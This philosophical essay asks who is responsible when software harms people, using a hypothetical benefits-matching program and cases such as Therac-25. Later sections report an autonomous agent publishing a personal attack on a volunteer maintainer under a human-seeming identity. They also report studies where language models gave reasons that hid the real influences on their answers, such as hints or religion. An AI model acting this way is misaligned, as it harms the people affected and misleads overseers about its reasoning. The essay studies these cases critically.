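Floridi and Sanders's recommendations for dealing with a harmful program are less controversial. They say its operators should monitor and correct it, disconnect it from the network if that fails, and as a last resort delete it without keeping a copy. Antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. Floridi and Sanders do not regard these measures as punishment.

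They would decide whether a program is good or bad by setting a threshold. An email filter might count as good if it misfiles no more than a fixed percentage of messages. Suppose the benefits agency tolerates one wrongly stopped payment per 1,000 checked. If the program checks 40,000 payments a year and wrongly stops 30, its error rate is 0.75 per 1,000, so it counts as good. The woman is one of the 30. A threshold may be a sensible way to decide whether to keep using a program, but it can't determine whether her payment should have stopped. The people who set the threshold decided how many such mistakes were acceptable, so they bear some responsibility even when the program passes.

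People may not need to call the program an agent to correct or delete it. Brey (2014) instead proposes the term "moral factor" for any part of a social or material arrangement that has moral implications. The matching rule and the caseworker's single-button screen would both be moral factors. An investigator could study what each contributed to the harm without suggesting that either had taken over anyone's duties.

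Floridi and Sanders come closer to suggesting this. They propose dealing directly with a faulty agent instead of looking for its creator, because software often has no single creator. Teams write it using components from elsewhere, and other people maintain it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to their article, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders's definition of accountability doesn't imply that it could. A learning program and the people who decided to release it might both be sources of the same harm.

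### Quasi-responsibility

In *Responsible computers?*, Bernd Carsten Stahl (2006) argues that responsibility is a social device for bringing about desirable results, usually by rewarding or punishing people for what they have done. On his account, punishment is morally valuable mainly because it deters. The traditional conditions for responsibility matter because a threat deters only someone who can foresee the punishment and would mind it. On this view, if holding computers responsible did enough good, it would not matter that they fail those conditions.

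Stahl recognised that this argument could not show that computers really are responsible, because calling them responsible could be useful without being true. He therefore gave the practice a separate name, quasi-responsibility. Holding a computer quasi-responsible means attaching sanctions to it for an outcome without asking whether it is a person or an agent. He thinks computers make decisions in a useful sense, since a red light and a policeman can have the same effect on a driver, but he makes no claim about what happens inside the light.

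Stahl's main example is the business software that a large multinational company uses to collect data, model markets and structure its decisions. Such a system can affect profits and lead the company to replace workers. Programmers have put centuries of combined work into it, so what it does can rarely be traced to any one of them. Stahl would attribute the results to the system itself, along with any blame, praise or financial liability. People who disapprove might then stop using it, or a legal process might sentence it to death, by which he means banning any further use.

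He admits that sanctions on the system would ultimately affect the company's chief executive and shareholders, as well as the system's users, developers and vendor. He still thinks the system is worth sanctioning, because it is often unclear how to distribute responsibility among these people, and most of them may have known too little to be responsible in the ordinary sense.

This would be useful in the benefits case. A tribunal could order the agency to stop using the program as soon as the matches were clearly unreliable, even if it took another two years to establish who had been careless. But the tribunal could do this without calling the program even quasi-responsible, just as a food inspector can condemn a batch of meat without holding the meat responsible. Stahl's term adds something only if blaming a system changes how people behave towards it, for instance if they refuse to use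 it when they would otherwise have carried on. He suggests that this might happen but offers no evidence that it does.

A ban may also be a weak deterrent. Stahl accepts that computers cannot be punished in the usual way because they have no fear, so a ban can deter only the people who stand to lose by it. The vendor will not lose much if it can sell the same matching rule under a new name a month later. To prevent this, the tribunal would have to say exactly what it was banning, such as the rule, the program or anything the vendor derives from them. Stahl leaves open where a quasi-responsible computer begins and ends, and even whether it consists of the hardware, the software or both.

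He also lets the stakeholders decide what counts as socially useful. The woman might not hear about that decision, but the agency and the vendor would certainly take part in it. They could reasonably find it useful to retire an embarrassing program and move on, even though getting her money would be more useful to her.

### Treating machines like companies

Stahl does not try to say which parts of ordinary responsibility a machine could have. Daniel Tigard took up this question in 2021, arguing that people can hold machines responsible in some senses but not in others. David Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability helps show what these senses might be. If a learning program regularly confused people with common surnames, an engineer could attribute a wrong match to this tendency rather than to a freak error. The program could also produce a log, and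 the agency could restrict or delete the program.

Each of these only partly resembles something people do with a responsible person. Shoemaker's attributability concerns an agent's character, and a tendency to confuse surnames hardly amounts to character. A log may record the cause of a decision without recording anybody's reasons for it. Deleting the program imposes a consequence, but it does not address a lack of regard for the woman, because the program never had any regard for anyone.

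Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that some machines could qualify for more than this. Laukyte reasons that people already treat companies and other non-human organised groups as having rights and responsibilities, so it would be inconsistent to refuse these to a machine that met the same conditions. The conditions for responsibility come from List's earlier work with Philip Pettit: a morally significant choice, the ability to judge what is right, and control.

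Machines can face morally significant choices. Laukyte imagines a military robot that comes across a child soldier preparing to shoot at civilians. The result will matter morally whether or not the robot fires.

Control is more difficult, because the designers might seem to have all of it. List and Pettit dealt with a similar problem about groups, which act only through their members. They replied that a group can control what its members do on its behalf, just as people control their actions even though neurons carry them out. Laukyte extends this reply to machines and their designers. But the vendor's engineers had plans for the matching program and could change its rule whenever they liked, whereas a person's neurons have no plans for that person.

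Laukyte acknowledges that the ability to make moral judgments is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. Unlike a company, a machine has no members who can make such judgments for it. Laukyte answers that machines might acquire the ability in future, perhaps by learning from how people behave, and that in the meantime people can interpret a machine's behaviour as if it came from moral reasoning.

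These answers set different standards. If machines still have to acquire the ability to reason morally, the ordinary standard applies, and a machine without that ability does not meet it. The standard is much lower if a machine only has to behave as if it were reasoning morally. A program that copied sound decisions from old case files might then be responsible without understanding what made them sound.

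Another difference between a company and a program would probably matter more to the woman. When a court orders a company to pay a debt, it can pay from its own bank account, whether or not it has anything like a mind, but a program owns nothing. To pay her, it would need legal personhood, the capacity to hold property and owe debts in law, and then somebody would have to give it money.

### What does it mean to share responsibility?

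A more modest proposal is to give the machine part of the responsibility and leave the rest with people. Naoe (2025) proposes that responsibility in networks of people and artefacts may be "unevenly distributed across the network", partly according to roles.

Giving a computer a share of the responsibility is an attractive idea when many things contribute to a harm. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to the deaths of three of them. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and inadequate investigation of the early accidents among the causes. Any one person's mistakes might not have killed anybody on their own.

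But sharing something can mean dividing it, as people share a bill, or having all of it together with others, as parents share responsibility for a child. When someone new joins, each person is left with less only if the thing is divided.

Suppose the agency, the vendor and the program share responsibility for the woman's 2,700, with the agency owing 50 percent, the vendor 30 percent and the program 20 percent. The program cannot pay its share of 540. The agency and the vendor would each have paid more if they had divided the full 2,700 between themselves in the same five-to-three proportion.

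| | Program has no share | Program has an unfunded 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency pays | 1,687.50 | 1,350.00 |
| Vendor pays | 1,012.50 | 810.00 |
| Program pays | – | 0.00 |
| Woman receives | 2,700.00 | 2,160.00 |

Giving the program a share saves the agency 337.50 and the vendor 202.50, which add up to the 540 that the woman loses.

Somebody could fund the program's share, and there is a case for making the agency and the vendor do it. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends that when nobody seems to be responsible for a harm, responsibility should go primarily to people according to their prior control and their expectation of personal benefit. The agency chose to use the program and presumably hoped to save staff time, while the vendor wrote and sold it. But if they fund the 540 in the same five-to-three proportion, each pays exactly what it would have paid if the program had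 no share. If taxpayers or an insurance pool fund it instead, the woman still receives everything she should, but the agency and the vendor keep their savings. There may be good reasons to pool the cost of errors this way, but they concern who can best afford the loss and don't depend on the program being responsible for anything.

John Ladd held that one person's being responsible does not make anyone else less responsible. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a similar view, quoting the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". Zimmerman distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death, and neither can use the other's bullet as an excuse. By the same reasoning, the agency cannot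 use the program as an excuse, even if the program is a responsible agent.

It is harder to say how responsible each party is when no single contribution would have been enough. In another version of the assassins case, it takes both bullets to kill the man. The philosopher Sara Bernstein proposed that each person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution. Kiener accepts this principle but not her argument for it, and points out that its results depend on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less when both bullets are needed than when either would have been enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the man would have lived if either assassin had not fired.

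The benefits case resembles the version in which both bullets are needed. The payment stopped because the program produced a false match and the caseworker approved it. Philosophers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about how much each contributed. Somebody would have to choose a figure like 20 percent for the program, because the facts of the woman's case would not determine it. The agency and the vendor would both prefer a higher figure.

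Kiener also argues that answerability does not come in degrees. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to explain themselves, or make it reasonable to ask somebody else first, but it does not remove the obligation. The woman might ask other people before an engineer who wrote one line of the matching rule, but he would still have an obligation to explain his part to her.

The woman cannot collect 2,700 from each person who is fully responsible, because the debt is settled once that amount has been paid. Blame has no fixed total. If two caseworkers should each have checked her file and neither did, both could be entirely to blame, although the agency would still owe her only 2,700. The cost of putting the harm right therefore has to be divided, even though responsibility for it is not exclusive. The program did a fifth of the work, but it does not follow that the people involved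 are a fifth less responsible.

The program might still affect how much blame the caseworker deserves. If it gave him no way of knowing that the match was false, he has the excuse of ignorance. He would have the same excuse if the false information had come from a misprinted form, so it does not depend on the program sharing the blame.

### Does blaming the program let people off?

In 2006 Deborah Johnson warned that treating computers as any kind of moral agent disconnects what a computer does from what people do in making and using it. Attention then shifts to the machine and away from the people who could have designed it differently or decided not to use it. For example, an agency could truthfully announce that "the program made an error, and we have withdrawn it" without saying who chose a rule that could match two people with the same name and date of birth.

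Stahl says that holding a computer quasi-responsible should make it easier to hold people responsible too, and should not excuse people in general. Like Bechtel, he thinks people are responsible for preparing computers to take responsibility, and he calls for institutions that would make designers, programmers, managers and users accountable.

If responsibility is not exclusive, Stahl is right that blaming the program gives nobody an excuse. But Johnson is concerned with what people will do, and an agency that can close a complaint by retiring a program has a motive not to look any further. The institutions Stahl wants would have to exist before anyone started blaming programs. If they did, and the woman could already get the agency to explain the decision and pay her, the purpose of blaming the program would be less clear.

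Ruling against the program might help find other people with the same complaint. If a tribunal found only that the caseworker had been careless, the agency might review only the matches he had approved. A finding against the program would give the agency a reason to review every payment the program had stopped, including those of the other 29 people who had wrongly lost their money that year.

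## Are there harms for which no person can fairly be blamed?

People are most tempted to blame a program when there seems to be nobody else to blame. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, describes a responsibility gap as a case where the leading theories assign less responsibility than people strongly feel somebody ought to bear. Most people would expect somebody to answer for the woman's missing 2,700, whereas a storm that sinks a ship leaves no such gap because nobody expects a person to answer for the weather.

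### Machines that learn in use

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn will cause more and more harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which takes both knowledge and a choice.
2. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual, written or understood, that describes what it will do. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. If someone burns down their house with a candle, it is their fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's.
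3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Such a machine learns by trial and error. Some of its mistakes are therefore part of how it works, and no engineer could have removed them.
5. People often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or stands in for an expert who is not available.
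6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning.

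The matching program falls outside this argument because it applies a fixed rule that the vendor's engineers can read. A replacement that learned from caseworkers' corrections would be closer to the lift. It might start treating a common surname as evidence of a match, even though no engineer chose that rule.

The claim that people cannot supervise these machines is doubtful in a case like this one. Matthias's example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. But he also counted supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic. A benefits agency that employs caseworkers could pay them to open the files, and if it decides to save that money, it accepts a risk it could have reduced.

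Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who launched it did not choose them. Sparrow thought that the weapon could not be responsible either, since nobody could punish it. He held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. The argument requires a weapon independent enough to choose targets in place of the officer, but not sophisticated enough to be responsible itself.

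In 2016, John Danaher described what he called the retribution gap. When someone causes a serious harm, people want to see a culprit punished. Danaher expected robots to cause more of these harms and people to keep looking for culprits, even though robots are not fit to be punished and the people behind them may not deserve it. Compensation would not close this gap, because a fully compensated victim can still want someone to suffer for what happened. Unlike the gaps that Matthias and Sparrow described, this one would shrink if people cared less about retribution.

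### Nobody to blame, or nobody found?

Helen Nissenbaum had already described four barriers to accountability in 1996, which Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) summarise in *No One to Blame*. In the problem of many hands, so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to single anyone out. People also dismiss errors as bugs that nobody intended, or use the computer as a scapegoat. Companies claim the benefits of owning software while disclaiming liability for its harms. These barriers make responsible people hard to identify or hold to account, whereas Matthias argued that sometimes no one is responsible.

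The Therac-25 radiation machine is the standard example. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, corrected the mistake and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which its documentation did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received much too small a dose, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. But he had received a massive overdose and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when he had been prescribed 180.

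Many people contributed to this accident, although only one person wrote the software. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. The software contained bugs, partly because it let several tasks use the same memory without properly coordinating them. But an earlier model, the Therac-20, had related bugs and injured nobody, because its hardware stopped the beam in dangerous conditions. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, decided not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25. The bugs are therefore no excuse for whoever made this decision.

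The company claimed proprietary rights to the software's design, and lawyers in one lawsuit could not get it to provide information about the programmer. At first the company attributed one overdose to a faulty switch rather than the computer, and at Tyler its engineers suggested an electrical problem.

The company could be blamed for a lot. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. According to the hospital's physicist, the company's staff said after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had received a report of one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July. The machine did not learn, and better testing could have exposed its faults. The case does not support Matthias's argument, because people did deserve blame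 and the difficulty was in dividing it among them.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps. They also point out that bureaucracies and companies could create such gaps long before machine learning.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the benefits case |
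|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The engineers, the agency and the caseworker all have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The caseworker cannot tell a colleague why he stopped the payment |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their conduct to a public body that can judge it | The agency cannot tell a tribunal how the match works |
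| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and are able and motivated to do it | The engineers think only about how many matches the program finds |

The gaps do not always occur together. The engineers might be clearly careless, and so culpable, while the agency still could not explain the match because the vendor kept its rule secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this public accountability gap partly to a change in who exercises discretion within government. Caseworkers used to decide individual cases, but now the people who turn the law into software and manage the data, often as private contractors, determine much of the outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors that could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems in some American states.

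Even if everyone is willing to talk, each person may say that the responsibility lies elsewhere. According to Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, the designers might say that they only built an early framework, the testers that they checked the system met its requirements, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operators that the system acted by itself. Longo adds that appointing a human supervisor does not solve the problem unless the supervisor understands the system and has the power to change what it does. A caseworker with a single button has neither the understanding nor the power, but he may well be blamed because his name is on the decision.

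### Answering for the risk

Sebastian Köhler and colleagues replied to Matthias in 2017 that people who knowingly use an unpredictable machine can be responsible for taking that risk. Suppose a learning program wrongly stops as many payments as the matching program, about 30 a year. At the start of the year, the agency can expect about 30 such errors but cannot know whom they will affect. Matthias considered and dismissed this kind of knowledge because a statistic cannot guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But a company that knows one in a thousand of its heaters will catch fire is at fault for selling them even if it doesn't know which ones will.

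Matthias came close to conceding this. In a footnote, he allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. He called this "a different point", but his critics consider it the main one. He also replied that there might not have been a safer kind of lift to sell. This is a good defence if the choice was between a learning lift and no lift, but the agency had another option. It could have used the program only to suggest cases for a caseworker to check.

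Johannes Himmelreich made a related argument about weapons in 2019. He argued that an officer who can decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon has an important kind of control over whether it does harm, even if the weapon then selects the targets. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for deploying an unpredictable weapon that unlawfully kills civilians. They are less sure about the developers, who usually have less say over whether anyone uses the weapon.

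Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that people have several ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new technology. Even if nobody deserves punishment for the stopped payment, for instance, the woman can still demand an explanation from the agency and insist that it change how it works.

These arguments show that many supposed gaps are not gaps, but they are less successful when everyone has been careful. Suppose the agency tested the program thoroughly, found that it made far fewer errors than caseworkers, warned people about the remaining errors and corrected them quickly. Using the program might then be justified, and it would be odd to blame the agency for each of the 30 errors. Someone could have to answer for taking the risk without being to blame for the harm.

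Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept such gaps. In their view, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain it, a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs is also more optimistic, and he challenges the pessimists to say more about when gaps occur and why they matter.

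Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that experts already know what reasonable care means for bridges, but not for learning systems. If engineers decide what is technologically feasible, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when the public would disagree. Courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions in judging medical negligence, but have since become more willing to find those opinions unreasonable. The same could happen with engineers' opinions about software. This is a strong objection to letting engineers set the standard, but it does not show that someone is always at fault when a system meets a properly chosen standard and still makes a mistake.

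### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener argues that a person can close a gap by taking responsibility for the harm. He compares this to consent, where people can change what is permissible just by agreeing to it. The head of the agency could make herself answerable for the program's errors by declaring that she will answer for them, even after the woman had lost her money. Kiener does not think this would make her deserve blame, which seems right, because people do not become guilty by saying they are.

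In 2022, Trystan Goetze argued that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build, and should take responsibility for the harm those systems do even when it is not their fault. Similarly, parents who did nothing wrong may still apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, while a passing stranger would have no reason to.

Nyholm and Lang apply this idea to healthcare systems whose workings doctors cannot inspect. They argue that such systems create responsibility gaps, and that it is permissible to use them if the relevant people voluntarily take some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. But if a hospital uses the system and nobody volunteers, the patient is no better off, so it would be safer to make accepting this responsibility a condition of using the system.

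Someone who volunteers to answer for a decision may also be unable to explain it. The head of the agency could explain why she bought a learning program and how she tested it, but not why it matched the woman to another person's earnings. The agency head would have taken responsibility for the error, but the moral accountability gap would remain.

### When no one could have prevented it alone

Responsibility gaps can also arise from the rules for making a decision, however well everyone understands them. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines these gaps formally. It models a decision as a set of participants, the choices open to each, and a constraint that separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. A participant is responsible for an unacceptable outcome if they had a choice that would have prevented it whatever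 the others did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had such a choice, and responsibility is diffuse if more than one participant did.

In one example, an innocent prisoner on death row asks for clemency, which requires the support of both a board and the state governor. Let *b* be 1 if the board supports clemency and 0 if it does not, and let *g* be the same for the governor. The only acceptable outcome is *b* = *g* = 1.

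| | Governor grants (*g* = 1) | Governor refuses (*g* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Board supports (*b* = 1) | Clemency | Execution |
| Board refuses (*b* = 0) | Execution | Execution |

If the board and the governor choose at the same time, neither can guarantee clemency, so all three executions fall in the gap. If the board goes first and the governor knows it supported clemency, the governor can save the prisoner and is responsible for failing to. If the board refuses, the governor can do nothing, and the board can still point out that the governor might have refused anyway, so only the two cases in which the board refuses (*b* = 0) remain in the gap.

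This result is strange, because a board that refuses has made the execution certain. The definition would also excuse both of Zimmerman's assassins when either bullet would have been enough. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another sense of responsibility, in which anyone who ensures an outcome is responsible for it. They credit their own definition to Frankfurt, although he meant his case of Black and Jones to refute the principle behind it.

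In a companion article, *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest a repair. They call someone second-order responsible if that person could have prevented the gap, meaning the situation in which nobody is responsible for the outcome. If the board had supported clemency, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the death. A board that refuses is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death. If *n* participants each act once, in a fixed order, and an acceptable outcome is possible, then somebody is always responsible at some level from 1 to *n*.

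Finding the gaps in advance may be difficult when there are many participants. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a mechanism is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. Roughly, this means that it is as hard as deciding whether any logical formula of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*" is true, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that always works.

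The benefits agency could create such a gap with a rule that a payment continues only if a caseworker and a data officer both reject the match. If both let a false match through, each could say that their rejection alone would not have kept the payment going. The agency could remove the gap by letting either of them keep the payment going. Both would then be responsible if they let it stop. Jiang and Naumov regard this shared responsibility as a fault in a mechanism because each person can blame the other, but the woman would probably rather have two people who could each have helped her than none.

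The model leaves out what people could have known, which was central to Matthias's argument. In the original case, the caseworker could have kept the payment going by refusing to click, so the definition makes him responsible even if he had no way to know that the match was false. A mechanism can therefore have no gaps under this definition even when everyone involved can plead ignorance.

### What practitioners report

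Nguyen and colleagues identified 20 conditions, in nine groups, that they say can make accountability unachievable. Their August 2026 study drew on 15 published papers and interviews with 27 professionals who work with AI: 13 from technical fields, 7 from law and 7 who study or manage the social side of AI. The interviewees had an average of six years' experience.

Two of the conditions appeared only in the interviews. One was that people building or running AI systems were unaware of, or had no contact with, the ethical and professional standards that applied to them, which the researchers found in 20 passages. The other was the assertion that nobody can sanction a machine. One engineering manager said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Unclear or conflicting rules came up in 38 interview passages and 18 passages from the papers, while the opacity of AI systems came up in 16 interview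 passages and 54 from the papers. These counts measure how much material supported each condition, not how common the condition is, but they suggest that scholars and practitioners worry about different things.

Some interviewees raised Matthias's problem. A researcher wondered whether a developer who set a model's starting parameters was still accountable after the model had learned by itself for six months. An engineer said that in traditional software you can trace a problem to a particular line of a file, but that doing so is much harder with AI.

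The researchers then applied their 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent carry out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. It used an identity that could pass for human, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions. They admit that the number may be high partly because they picked an unusually autonomous system with a well-documented incident.

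Their claim that accountability can be unachievable "regardless of effort" is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the current arrangement stays in place. If agents like this one had to carry the name of a registered operator, the volunteer would have known whom to contact. The researchers accept that new rules could in principle overcome most of the conditions. No rule could overcome the rest, which concern what a machine lacks, such as the ability to experience punishment. These are reasons to doubt that a machine can be accountable, but they don't excuse its operator. The researchers suggest assigning liability to people regardless of fault, or restricting where such systems operate.

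### Would a responsible machine fill the gaps?

Holding the program responsible would close the culpability gap only if the program deserved blame. A machine that met Dennett's or List's conditions might deserve it, even if every person involved had been careful. The matching program does not meet those conditions, so blaming it would make it a scapegoat and at best satisfy the desire for a culprit that Danaher described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value blame partly because it encourages people to prevent harm. Blaming a program, like Stahl's bans, could encourage prevention only through the people who stood to lose by it.

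Moral accountability depends on explanations. If a program could accurately report that it stopped a woman's payment because two names and dates of birth matched, the caseworker who clicked "approve" could pass this on to her or to a colleague, whether or not anyone considered the program responsible. Calling the program responsible would not give him an explanation if the program couldn't produce one. Either way, he would still have to explain for himself why he clicked "approve".

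The public accountability gap might widen if the agency could send the program to answer in its officials' place. A tribunal that wants to know why the agency chose the program, how many errors it expected and why it ignored complaints is asking about decisions that officials made. The tribunal might learn from the program how the match worked, but not why anyone had thought the rule was good enough. Officials would also have less reason to fear the tribunal's judgment.

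A capable machine could help most with active responsibility. A program that recognised weak evidence and refused to stop a payment based on it would prevent harm, which would help the woman more than finding someone to blame afterwards. But its engineers would have to want it to refuse, and the agency would have to let it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that making artificial agents legal persons could draw attention away from people's own duty to prevent harm. An engineer who expects the program to be blamed has one less reason to ask what happens when two people share a name and a date of birth.

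## What could a harmed person get from a responsible computer?

Even if a program met every condition for moral responsibility, and everyone blamed it for stopping the woman's benefit, the agency would still owe her 2,700. She would probably want the money first, but she might also want to know why her benefit stopped, hear somebody admit that this was wrong, recover what the mistake cost her, see someone punished, and feel sure that it won't happen again. A computer could provide some of these without being responsible, but there are others it couldn't provide even if it were.

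### A true explanation

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people who use AI to make decisions owe reasons to those whom the decisions affect. He starts from the familiar condition that people must know what they are doing to be responsible for it, which for Aristotle included knowing what instrument they were using. A caseworker who cannot tell how the program matches people does not know his instrument, so he needs an explanation for his own sake. The person affected by the decision, whom Coeckelbergh calls the responsibility patient, can also rightfully ask why it happened. A program that gave the caseworker a perfect explanation would therefore not be enough if he told her nothing.

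Coeckelbergh assumes, without arguing for it, that only human beings can be responsible or really give reasons. He considers a machine's report on its own workings useful because it helps a person to answer. That person doesn't have to list every cause, since people normally select what the listener wants to know. But they must be able to imagine what the listener will ask, and he recommends finding out from people in the listener's position what kind of explanation they need.

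His conclusion about people would hold even if his assumption were wrong. If a machine could give reasons, it would owe the woman its reasons for the match, but the agency would still owe her its reasons for relying on a name and a date of birth. Coeckelbergh also asks whether society should allow automation so fast that people can only ask "Why?" when it is too late. Missile defence may require such speed, but a benefit payment can usually wait a day while someone checks the file.

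The matching program can give a true account of its part because the rule in its log is the rule that stopped the payment. This is less certain if the agency replaces it with a large language model. Such a model can write out a series of steps before its answer, known as a chain of thought, and these steps may look like its reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for trusting them as an explanation:

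1. The steps are causally relevant, so that changing one would make a difference to the answer.
2. The answer depends on the steps, which do not merely rationalise a choice that the model made for another reason.
3. The steps include every critical cause of the answer.
4. The steps are sound by the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

They are less strict about the fourth, because an accurate account of bad reasoning will itself be unsound.

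In some of the experiments Barez and colleagues review, researchers slipped an answer into the question and checked whether the model mentioned it. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the inserted answer only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but tracing its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value to fit. A note saying "probable fraud" in the woman's file could similarly decide her case while the written reasons discussed only her earnings. Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that tests using hints can overstate the problem.

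The experiments closest to her situation are in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The paper compared two versions of each application that differed in one respect, to find factors that changed decisions without appearing among the model's reasons. In one pair, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change reversed its decision, it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses.

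A benefits agency could run the same kind of test. Suppose it took 1,000 files and made two versions of each, one with a common surname and one with a rare surname. Let *b* be the number of files in which the payment stopped only with the common surname, and *c* the number in which it stopped only with the rare one. The files in which both versions had the same outcome provide no evidence either way. Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares *b* and *c* by calculating

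(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 40 and *c* is 10, the result is 900/50, or 18. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so with a result of 18, the surname almost certainly made a difference. The agency would then read the reasons for the 50 decisions that changed. By the researchers' standard, the influence counts as unstated if the model cited the surname in no more than 15 of them (30 percent).

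The woman could not discover this herself, because she sees only one decision and one set of reasons, which may be sensible. The agency could rerun her file with a different surname, but she has no way to do so. The effects the researchers found were fairly small. In the hiring task, they mostly favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names, by about three to five percentage points. For many other combinations of model and factor, the model did cite the factor, so a model's stated reasons are worth reading but need checking.

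*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a related mismatch in immigration decisions. The models, which included the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote that gender should not influence the outcome, but their choices between applicants slightly favored women, as human decisions had. The models had not strictly misdescribed their choices, because they wrote only about what should matter. But an applicant who received that statement as an explanation could easily think gender had played no part in the decision.

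According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but it can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model may not need to write anything to compare two names and two dates of birth, so an agency should be especially careful about trusting a fluent explanation of such a simple match. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so the agency cannot rely on a test that somebody else ran on another task.

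Engineers can improve a model's explanations in two ways. *Lie to Me* describes one, in which the model translates a question into computer code that then determines the answer. The code accurately shows how the answer followed, much as the matching program's log does, although the model's translation could still be wrong. Engineers can also change whatever the model called decisive and check whether its answer changes as its reasons imply. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, proposes using such tests to train models as well as to judge them.

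A model's stated reasons can also leave out what it was unable to check. If a model decided a person's case without being able to open the record containing her identity number, that would be the most useful fact to include in the explanation, because she would then know what to send.

### Acknowledgement and apology

A person who apologises admits having done something, accepts that it was wrong and intends to act differently. A chatbot can produce words that express all three. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares users' preferences among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. It also considers the objection that such words are not an apology at all, because a chatbot arguably cannot hold beliefs or form intentions.

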